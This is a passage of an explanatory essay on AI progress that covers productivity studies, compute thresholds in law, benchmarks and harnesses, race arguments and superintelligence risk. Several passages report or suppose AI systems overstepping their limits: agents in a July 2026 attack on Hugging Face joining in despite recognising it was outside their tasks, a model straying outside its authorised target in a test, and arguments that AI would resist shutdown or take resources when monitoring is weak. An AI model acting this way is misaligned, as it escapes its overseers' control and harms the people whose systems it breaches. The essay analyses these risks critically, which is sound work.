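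An experiment at Anthropic shows both the strength and the limits of this method. Agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieved by itself and what the strong model achieved when it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. They designed their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the methods that scored well did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

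### Productivity studies in 2026

Anthropic also reported a much larger number from a test it regularly gives its models. Each model gets code that trains a small AI model and is asked to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

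The 52 measures how much faster the finished code runs than the original, but it is easy to misread as the factor by which Claude speeds up research. According to a footnote, it depends on how much room for improvement the original code left and does not represent a real-world training speed-up. Even if it did carry over to real training, a project that spent a tenth of its time running such code would take only about 10 per cent less time. The task also has a clear goal, a timer and automatic checks, which are ideal conditions for repeated attempts.

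In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its AI development. This is consistent with the 52-fold result, which describes a single well-defined task rather than the whole development process. It is also consistent with the company's March survey of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and people can produce more without the organisation advancing at the same rate.

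*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer had set a target of doubling engineers' output within a year, measured by merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that the company has accepted. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the target. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier records and with colleagues in the same month, and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase, because developers chose when to start using it and other statistical methods gave smaller estimates.

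Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment from 39 to 21 per cent. By the end, automated review covered 84 per cent of pull requests. The company increased *p* in the formula by handing a slow human step to machines, which is an improvement only if the machines review as well as people did. The rate at which developers reversed changes stayed flat, which is reassuring, but this measure misses many faults that appear later or never lead to a reversal.

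The same study suggests that computing power can be a misleading measure of progress. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The company in the study had generous AI budgets and many new code repositories, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

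A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), examined both the writing and the use of code, drawing on data from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 per cent, interactive agents brought the cumulative gain to 140 per cent, and autonomous agents to 180 per cent. But developers started only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases, according to MIT Sloan. App stores received moderately more new apps, but total usage did not increase.

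The speed-up formula can reproduce the gap between the growth in coding and the growth in releases. Coding activity rose by 180 per cent, to 2.8 times its old level. If coding became 2.8 times faster and made up about 36 per cent of the work of producing a release, releases would rise by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues measure something similar, the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, and estimate it at 0.25. A value this low means that plentiful AI coding does little to make up for scarce human effort.

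Neither study shows that the gains will stay this small. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gain grew as developers used the tools for longer, so a study that ended after a few weeks would have missed most of it. Flat app usage is an imperfect measure of value, because people have limited time for apps and a better app may replace a worse one without increasing total usage. But anyone who infers an equal rise in technological progress from a rise in coding activity repeats step 4 of the original argument.

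### Computing thresholds in law

Legislators also use computation as a stand-in for ability. They usually count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10^26. Running 10^15 operations a second each, 10,000 chips would reach the European threshold in about 12 days and the Californian one in about 116.

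These thresholds have a better basis than step 3, because more training compute can produce a more capable model rather than just a faster one. But training compute is only loosely related to capability. Better training methods achieve the same ability with less compute. If they halved the amount needed every year, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after a little over three years. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. They can run a finished model for longer on a problem, or have it make hundreds of attempts, without adding to its training compute. The risk also depends on what a model specialises in, so a small model for biology could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements.

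Governor Gavin Newsom of California made part of this criticism in September 2024, when he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. He warned that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. A year later he signed the present law, which still uses a compute threshold but imposes lighter duties. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about their new models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

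The case for a compute threshold is that it works as a first filter. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they train it, but nobody can test its abilities until it exists. The threshold also exempts nearly all small developers. Suppose that companies release 1,000 models in a year, that 10 are dangerous, and that 20 exceed the threshold, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Regulators can then find most of the dangerous models by examining 20 instead of 1,000. They would go wrong only if they assumed that the other 980 were all safe, when 2 are dangerous, or that all 20 were dangerous, when 12 are harmless.

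The European law allows for both errors. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology improves. Its guidelines of July 2025 also apply a compute threshold to companies that modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company takes on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute.

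The United States federal government, by contrast, dropped its reporting threshold in January 2025, when Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order requiring developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP. California's threshold took effect in January 2026. It includes computation used for later fine-tuning, which makes it harder for developers to stay below the threshold by training a model in stages. A state agency must review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

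## Intelligence as a single scale and as unlimited power

A compute threshold places every AI model on one line, from less computation to more. People often picture intelligence in the same way, with a mouse near the bottom, a genius some way up and superintelligence off the top of the page. Three inferences depend on this picture:

1. Intelligence is a single quantity, so of any two minds, one is the more intelligent or they are equal.
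2. A machine that succeeds at one hard task has moved up the scale, so it has taken a first step towards all the others.
3. A machine far enough up the scale can achieve anything.

Someone who accepts all three will conclude that a machine that proves a famous theorem will eventually control the world, and that its owner will control the world before it does.

### Kelly's case against a single scale

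Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, argues against the first inference in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog, The Technium. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla. No existing measure can rank them. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is poor at most other kinds of thinking. Kelly concludes that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept.

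He seems right about the animals, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that a person and two machines have these scores out of ten:

| | Planning | Mathematics | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Machine A | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Machine B | 8 | 9 | 9 |

Whether machine A is smarter than the person depends on how much weight each ability gets, so Kelly has a point in that case. Machine B is better than the person at all three abilities, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. Mathematicians call an ordering in which only some pairs can be ranked a partial order. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence describes something like machine B, since it requires superiority in virtually all cognitive domains, without reference to a single scale. The lack of a single scale therefore doesn't rule out superintelligence, as some sceptics argue it does.

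Kelly also argues that engineers cannot optimise everything at once, which would rule out machine B. His example is a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none of them very well. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task that person does. So he expects that AI systems will exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better".

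Trade-offs are real but most severe when resources are fixed. A penknife has to fit in a pocket, and a human brain has to run on about 20 watts. A data centre has neither constraint, so its owner could run one program for mathematics, another for negotiation and a third that passes each problem to the right specialist. Kelly grants that machines as a class already outdo people physically, and a worker who loses her job to ten machines is no better off than one who loses it to a single machine. If AI systems together outperformed people at virtually everything, governments would face much the same problem whether or not the systems counted as one entity.

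Kelly also asks why human intelligence might not already be at the maximum, but in chess and arithmetic it plainly isn't. His point that no ability can grow without limit is fair, but superintelligence only requires the limits to be well above human ability. He ends more cautiously than his title suggests. He puts the chance of some kind of AI singularity above zero, supports efforts to make AI safe, and compares the risk to an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but shouldn't govern the rest of policy. The argument about squirrels does little to support this judgement about probability.

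### One score for many tests

Kelly complained that nobody had a single metric for intelligence. AI models now have a candidate, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining 41 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Epoch likens the index to an IQ test and fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. It warns that scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other, and that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very good in its own field.

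Agreement between benchmarks is better evidence of a general capability than the existence of an index, since anyone can average unrelated numbers. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single underlying component accounts for about half the variation in scores. A second, much weaker component distinguishes models that are good at multi-step computer tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

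It is less clear why one component accounts for so much. A single ability may improve everything at once, which Epoch calls the "deep" explanation. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all, which it calls "contingent". The scores would look about the same either way. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Newer models may likewise be better at most things for unrelated reasons, and Epoch cautions that comparing models from very different years raises the correlations. *ADELE technical blog* adds that other researchers have found one factor or three, partly because they tested different sets of models.

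Which explanation is right matters for the second inference. If the deep explanation is right, a breakthrough in coding should also help in medicine. If the contingent one is right, developers must pay for each improvement separately, and progress will be broad only as long as they can fund it. Epoch slightly favours the contingent explanation because Claude's strength in coding did not bring equal strength in mathematics, but it describes this evidence as weak.

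The single score no longer works once people take the tests too. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. If ability were one number, whoever did better on the puzzles would also do better on the science questions. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore uses four scores instead. At the end of August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group, even committees of experts, on scientific knowledge. They were about level with a skilled generalist on long computer tasks, and probably ahead of the average person but behind experts on abstract puzzles.

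These estimates are rough, because the researchers had scores for only 6 per cent of the possible pairings of test-taker and test, and four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently. They also warn that the science tests reward breadth of recall more than the ability to do research. On one chemistry test, the expert baseline was 43 per cent and the best model scored 81 per cent, but few people would infer that the model was twice as good a chemist.

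### Two scores for one model

Uneven results can also come from how people run a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, although the company says the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics.

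OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

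OpenAI has an interest in a high score, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, has since confirmed that the set-up affects the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own memory features. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness. In a maximum-effort run on the same harness, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

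News reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, but the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web made this mistake too, as it acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8, which is still a very large gain.

Astra's two scores are useful for different purposes. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and thinks a future AGI should be able to pass under those conditions. A regulator who wants to know what Astra can do in the world should give more weight to the higher score, because customers and criminals can both use the memory features. The 7.8 per cent score partly reflects a setting, so a sceptic would be wrong to cite it as proof that language models cannot learn from experience. The 99.9 per cent score does not prove general intelligence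 either, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

### Mitchell's four fallacies, five years on

Mitchell's 2021 paper describes four fallacies about intelligence. The first is to treat narrow and general intelligence as points on a continuum, so that any success at a narrow task counts as progress towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

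The argument lacks a premise, that the method behind the success will also work on the remaining tasks. The premise was false for Deep Blue, the chess computer that people hailed as the first step of a revolution. But another of Mitchell's examples, OpenAI's GPT-3, was "called a 'step toward general intelligence'" and now looks like one, because training large models on broad collections of text did carry over to software, mathematics and much else. The results of 2025 and 2026 have weakened any suggestion that such claims are always empty, but anyone making one still needs to show that the method transfers.

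Mitchell's second fallacy is to assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines. She listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, which is no longer tenable. Her example of vision is also weaker now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a rise from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. This progress doesn't show that machines can walk down a crowded pavement, another of her examples. Her general warning still holds up well. A model that could solve an open problem in mathematics struggled with simple games, even if its lack of memory explains part of the failure.

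The third fallacy is to describe programs with words for human abilities, such as "reads" or "understands", and to name tests after the skills people hope they measure. Higher scores on these tests can't refute this criticism, because they don't show that the tests measure those skills.

The fourth fallacy Mitchell identifies is that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites evidence that human thought depends on the body and the emotions, and doubts that a purely rational superintelligence is possible. Recent results have weakened this part of her case the most, since systems without bodies now do well at mathematics and programming. Evidence about people was always an uncertain guide to machines. Kelly points out that birds fly by flapping, but engineers succeeded by attaching propellers to a fixed wing. A body may still matter for physical work, or for common sense in situations unlike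 the training data.

### Capability and power

The third inference is that a machine that exceeded people on every dimension that matters could achieve anything. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI's effects depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and that intelligence is a poor substitute for it. People today have much the same brains as people in the Stone Age but can change the planet's climate, because they have accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions.

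The need for experiments is one limit on turning capability into power. Kelly calls the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He argues that no amount of thought will reveal how a cell ages if nobody has collected the data, and that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. The second claim is too strong, because a cleverer physicist might find something in old data that everyone else had missed. But Kelly is right that a theory about the world eventually needs a test, and tests that depend on cells growing can't go faster than the cells do.

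Another limit is information. In some systems, small measurement errors grow until they make a forecast useless. If the error doubles every day and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches about a thousand times its original size, the forecast is good for about ten days, since 2^10 is 1,024. A superintelligence that measured the starting conditions ten times more accurately would gain only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 days. It also couldn't deduce some facts from what it already knew, because they are in people's heads or in locked files.

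Ordinary institutional checks also limit power. A bank checks who is opening an account, and a regulator can refuse to license a drug however brilliant its inventor is. Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to focus on the link between capability and power, for instance by giving AI systems no more access than a job requires.

People who fear superintelligence reply, with good reason, that a capable system could get around many of these limits. A system without a laboratory could earn money and pay one to run its experiments. It could persuade someone to provide a signature it needed, or break into a computer that held secret files. People have risen from obscurity to rule countries with little besides persuasion and organisation, and a machine better than any person at both would presumably find it easier. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can obtain access that nobody meant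 to give them.

OpenAI later built a test around that incident. Evaluators give a model a difficult or impossible task and check whether it strays outside its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time and that Astra never did. This is a company's result on its own test, and a zero there doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Still, the more capable model took less power for itself, so a model's tendency to take power can fall as its capability rises.

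The reply therefore only partly repairs the third inference. It shows how a capable system might gain power, but each route depends on how well other people defend against it, and the defenders will have AI systems too. It also doesn't remove the physical limits, since cells won't divide faster however much money is spent, even if that money could pay for a second collider. The claim that "enough intelligence can achieve anything" should be replaced with a more modest one that still justifies concern: a system far better than people at persuasion, business and computer intrusion could gain a dangerous amount of power unless others were ready for it.

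### "Whoever is first wins everything"

Politicians usually meet the third inference as an argument about a race. With its premises written out, it goes like this:

1. Some country or company will be first to build AGI.
2. Its AGI will soon improve itself into something far more capable than any rival's system.
3. Rivals will be unable to copy, steal or independently develop the same thing in time.
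4. The leader will turn its greater capability into decisive power.
5. The leader will remain in control of the system.
6. Therefore whoever is first wins everything, and we should race.

Premise 1 is nearly a truism if AGI arrives at all. The record of the last two years bears mainly on premise 3. These models took the lead from another company's on the Epoch index, according to a table that Epoch AI published in May 2026:

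| Release | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 156.6 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |

The margins are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so some of these changes may not be real. But a statistical tie supports the winner-takes-all argument no better than a brief lead does. The table is evidence against a permanent lead for one company, but because both companies are American, it is not evidence for or against a lead for one country.

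For countries, the lag of open-weight models is more informative, because anyone can download these models and Chinese companies make many of the best. Epoch found that in the first five months of 2026 they were on average four months behind the best closed models, a gap of 8 points. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. The lag is longer on other measures. In October 2026 Epoch put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Even a lag of eight months would give the leader little time to gain a decisive advantage.

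This small gap might grow. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models depends on capabilities extracted from American ones. If so, followers keep up partly because leaders sell access to their best systems. A company that kept its best model to itself and guarded it well could build a longer lead than the published scores suggest.

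Self-improvement is the best argument for premise 2. Past changes of leader can't refute it, because they happened before any company had a self-improving system of the required kind. If a follower is always four months behind and capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every year, the leader is about 1.26 times as capable as the follower (2^(4/12)). If AI researchers shorten the doubling time to a month, the same lag makes the leader 16 times as capable. If they shorten it to a week, the lag is about 17 doublings, and the leader is more than 100,000 times as capable.

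So a lead of a few months could be trivial or overwhelming, depending on how much AI speeds up AI research. These calculations assume that slow steps in research don't hold the leader back and that the follower doesn't benefit from the leader's discoveries. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration, which suggests that the extreme cases had not yet arrived but doesn't rule them out in the future.

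A large number is not enough to establish premise 4. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A government with a far more capable AI system than any other might also be unable or unwilling to use it against everyone else. A lead can still matter without being decisive. If one country could spend six months breaking into computers that others couldn't yet defend, that would be valuable to it and alarming to the others.

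Advocates of a race discuss premise 5 least, although their conclusion depends on it. Suppose that racing raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent, but also raises the chance that whoever is first loses control from 5 to 20 per cent, because everyone spends less time on safety. Give a value of 1 to being first and keeping control, 0 to a rival's being first and keeping control, and −*L* to anyone's losing control. The expected values are then:

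- without a race: 0.50 × 0.95 − 0.05*L* = 0.475 − 0.05*L*
- with a race: 0.70 × 0.80 − 0.20*L* = 0.56 − 0.20*L*

Racing is better only if *L* is below about 0.57. Someone who thinks that losing control would be worse than a rival's victory by even 0.6 of the difference between victory and defeat should prefer not to race. Racing could be the better choice with other numbers, for example if the rival were much more careless about safety. But an argument that leaves out *L* can't establish that a country should race.

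### The Commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission brought this argument to the United States Congress in an official proposal. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the top recommendation of the 32 it made that year was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission also wanted multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

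The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". That is close to what Bostrom means by superintelligence. A reader who takes AGI to mean a machine about as capable as an ordinary professional would underestimate what the Commission wanted the Pentagon to help acquire.

The commission's public case for urgency was much weaker than its conclusion required. Its report described the United States and China as "neck and neck", with the lead varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. That comparison covers many technologies and doesn't show that China was racing towards AGI in particular. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological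 change can often shift the global balance of power. History supports him, but his claim is much weaker than saying that the first country always wins everything. Critics called the evidence for the proposal threadbare.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project also assumes that people would know when they had built AGI and could control it. The scientists who built the atomic bomb could tell whether they had succeeded, and their government controlled the result. There is no agreed test for AGI, and the dispute is over whether anyone could control a machine that outdid "the sharpest human minds". A large public programme could still be sensible, perhaps because it would put the most dangerous research under tighter security than companies provide. But that would be an argument for government control, and it could also be a reason to go slower.

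Lawmakers had still not set up the programme in February 2025, when two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the plan with the press, according to Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). By that November the Commission's priorities had changed, and its new report listed a federal body for economic statecraft first, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The report also applied the language of the race to quantum technology. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes its claim that "whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy.

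In March 2026 the Commission's *Two Loops*, a paper by its research staff, repeated the 2024 definition of AGI but described a different kind of contest. Chinese factories that use open models generate industrial data, which Chinese companies can use to improve their products. The paper warned that even successful controls on training compute may not stop China from building an advantage this way. Eight months later, the House committee compared Chinese AI models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which spread through American networks because it was affordable and good enough. If that comparison is right, a country could build the most capable system first and still lose much of the market to a cheaper one.

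## Human motives attributed to machines

Whether a very capable machine would use its power against people depends partly on its goals. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so people guess at them from the most intelligent beings they know, which are other people. Anthropomorphism means attributing human motives, feelings or character to something without evidence that it has them. It leads some people to predict that such a machine will want to dominate us, and others to predict that it will be kind.

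### The cruel machine and the kind one

In June 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on a US House committee, opened a hearing on AI and China by playing a clip from *The Matrix*. He warned of a "rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control", according to Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. In the film, machines enslave humans and farm their bodies for electricity, a purpose that Eden calls highly unlikely.

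Legislators can reasonably worry about losing control of AI. But the film also suggests a motive, and viewers can easily supply an argument for it: powerful people often want to rule others, and a superintelligence would be more powerful than any person, so it would want to rule.

The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh made the opposite case in Arab News in October 2026. He objects, reasonably, that people project their own pursuit of power and status onto systems with a very different origin. But he then writes that the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest, and asks whether a much greater intelligence might find cruelty self-defeating. As an argument, this becomes:

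1. Among people, the most intelligent tend to be the kindest.
2. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than any person.
3. Therefore a superintelligence would probably be kind.

Step 1 rests on one man's impression of his acquaintances. Even if it is true of all people, it may not be true of machines, just as the link between speed and a healthy heart holds for runners but not for motorcycles. It may depend on things that people share and machines lack, such as a childhood and a need for other people's help.

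Rafizadeh adds that he is not using "intelligence" in its usual sense. If kindness is part of his definition, step 1 is true by definition, but then a machine that outdoes everyone at science and strategy might not count as intelligent, and step 2 fails. He suggests, more plausibly, that cooperation is more efficient than domination, but cooperation is most useful when the other side has something to offer or can retaliate. He concedes that nobody knows how such a system would behave and that catastrophe remains possible. He also mentions the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to build "maternal instincts" into AI, which would be unnecessary if intelligence led to kindness.

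### Risk without malice

The usual argument that superintelligence would be dangerous relies on two claims about goals, neither of which assumes hostile machines. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

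The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for convergence in 2008. He wrote that without special precautions an AI system "will resist being turned off" and try to acquire resources, because of "the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems". Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, quotes the passage in order to attack it. The full argument for risk runs:

1. A superintelligent system could have almost any final goal.
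2. Its developers may give it a goal that differs from what they want, because they describe it badly or train for the wrong thing.
3. For most such goals, it helps to stay switched on and to control more resources.
4. The system plans well enough to find this out, and acts accordingly.
5. People cannot stop it.
6. Therefore it may do great harm on the way to its goal without any wish to harm anyone.

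In 2003, Bostrom described a superintelligence whose well-meaning programmers mistakenly gave it the top goal of making paperclips. It turns first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The example is useful because the goal is so silly that nobody would suspect the machine of malice.

Premise 1 is only about what is possible. It is a good answer to the claim that intelligence guarantees kindness, but it doesn't show that a bad goal is likely. The argument depends on Premise 2 for that, and Premise 2 needs evidence about how training works in practice.

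A simple example shows why premise 3 is plausible. Suppose a system ranks five possible outcomes. One happens if its operators switch it off, and the other four require it to stay on. If every ranking is equally likely, there is an 80 per cent chance that the system ranks one of those four first. With 99 outcomes that require it to stay on, the chance rises to 99 per cent. But the example assumes that goals are random, whereas developers choose what to train for. If they train a system to stop whenever an operator asks, it may rank stopping first.

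Taking resources can also make a system less likely to succeed. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of completing its task, and that using other people's computers without permission would raise this to 95 per cent. If its operators notice, they shut it down and it fails. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, its chance of success falls to 0.80 × 0.95, or 76 per cent. The theft helps only if the chance of detection is below about 5 per cent. Good monitoring can therefore make honesty the better strategy even for a system whose only goal is to complete its task, although a superintelligence might be very hard to monitor.

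Eden notes that Omohundro's argument covers only certain systems, such as self-improving ones that maximise a measure of value, in particular circumstances such as a free market. Omohundro's warning that AIs would behave "like human sociopaths" begins with the condition "Without explicit goals to the contrary". People who omit this condition misrepresent him, as others have misrepresented Good by quoting his line about the last invention without its condition.

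### The nanny with a dopamine drip

Loosemore thinks the whole family of scenarios is incoherent. His main example is a machine that its programmers have told to make people happy, and which decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. The machine is supposedly too clever for anyone to stop, yet it concludes that benevolence might mean doing something violent to people against their will. If a person proposed this, he writes, most of us would question that person's sanity. His argument is roughly:

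1. A superintelligence would know that its own reasoning can go wrong.
2. Its programmers would tell it that the drip is an example of reasoning gone wrong.
3. If it went ahead anyway, it would be treating its conclusions as infallible.
4. No coherent intelligence could treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they are not.
5. Therefore no superintelligence would go ahead.

Defenders of the scenarios accuse critics like Loosemore of anthropomorphism for expecting a machine to share human common sense. Loosemore replies that he expects only logical consistency, which isn't unique to humans.

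This is a fair reply, but the argument also confuses two kinds of mistake. The machine might be wrong about whether the drip would produce the state it is aiming for, and a sensible machine would check. Or the programmers might have been wrong to give it that aim. The machine could agree that they had made a mistake and still have no reason to stop, unless it also aimed to do what they meant. A tax adviser can know what Parliament intended and use a loophole anyway without contradicting herself. Yudkowsky similarly warned against imagining a ghost in the machine that reads its own code and kindly corrects it.

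Loosemore's argument about design is stronger. He blames the scenarios on an old picture of AI as a logic engine that works from explicit statements. He proposes instead systems in which many simple elements settle on a result that satisfies a large number of weak constraints, and says that people, of whom there are about seven billion, are already such systems. Today's language models are closer to his proposal than to a logic engine, and they are usually good at working out what a user means.

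But understanding what people want doesn't guarantee doing it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. Some of the seven billion people Loosemore uses as examples are also tyrants. He predicts that even a badly designed machine would notice the contradiction and rewrite itself to be safe, but this assumes that the machine would prefer safety to its present goal.

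In 2022 Müller and Michael Cannon raised a different objection, that the argument for risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argued that explaining how a machine could surpass people at everything requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. But the orthogonality thesis, they said, is plausible only for a narrower skill, finding the means to a given end. One reply is that a machine with only the narrower skill could still be dangerous if it were far better than people at strategy and science. Another is that a machine able to question a goal might not be inclined to give it up, just as a person can understand the case for vegetarianism and still eat meat.

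In 2024, J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine convergence in agents with random desires. He found some bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and keep more options open. He found no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the result gives at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. Defenders can answer that developers don't choose goals at random, and that they train systems to finish long and difficult tasks, which more resources often help with. This seems right, but it means that convergence depends on the particular system and how a company trains it, and is not a general truth about intelligence.

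### When talk of goals is useful

Some critics reject all talk of machine goals. An article in Persuasion, replying to a call for a treaty against superintelligence, says that the scenario of machines escaping control is familiar because it is "a persistent trope of science fiction". It also calls it preposterous to think that AI systems will develop their own goals and decide to exterminate humanity. But a scenario's appearance in fiction is poor evidence that it won't happen, since novelists wrote about journeys to the moon long before anyone made one.

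The same article asks readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and notice how much more plausible this sounds. Perhaps it does, but precautions can be necessary even when a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. A car needs brakes even though it is much more likely to take its driver to work than to kill her.

The article's author also writes that his self-driving Tesla "understands enough about the world" to know that "the grocery store" means his local Safeway. This description is sensible because it predicts where the car will go. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. Someone who takes it treats an object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The alternatives are to predict the object's behavior from physics or from what its makers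 designed it to do.

A chess computer is the standard example. Nobody could predict its moves from the physics of its circuits, and few people could predict them from its code. But anyone who supposes that it wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen. The prediction doesn't require the computer to feel anything.

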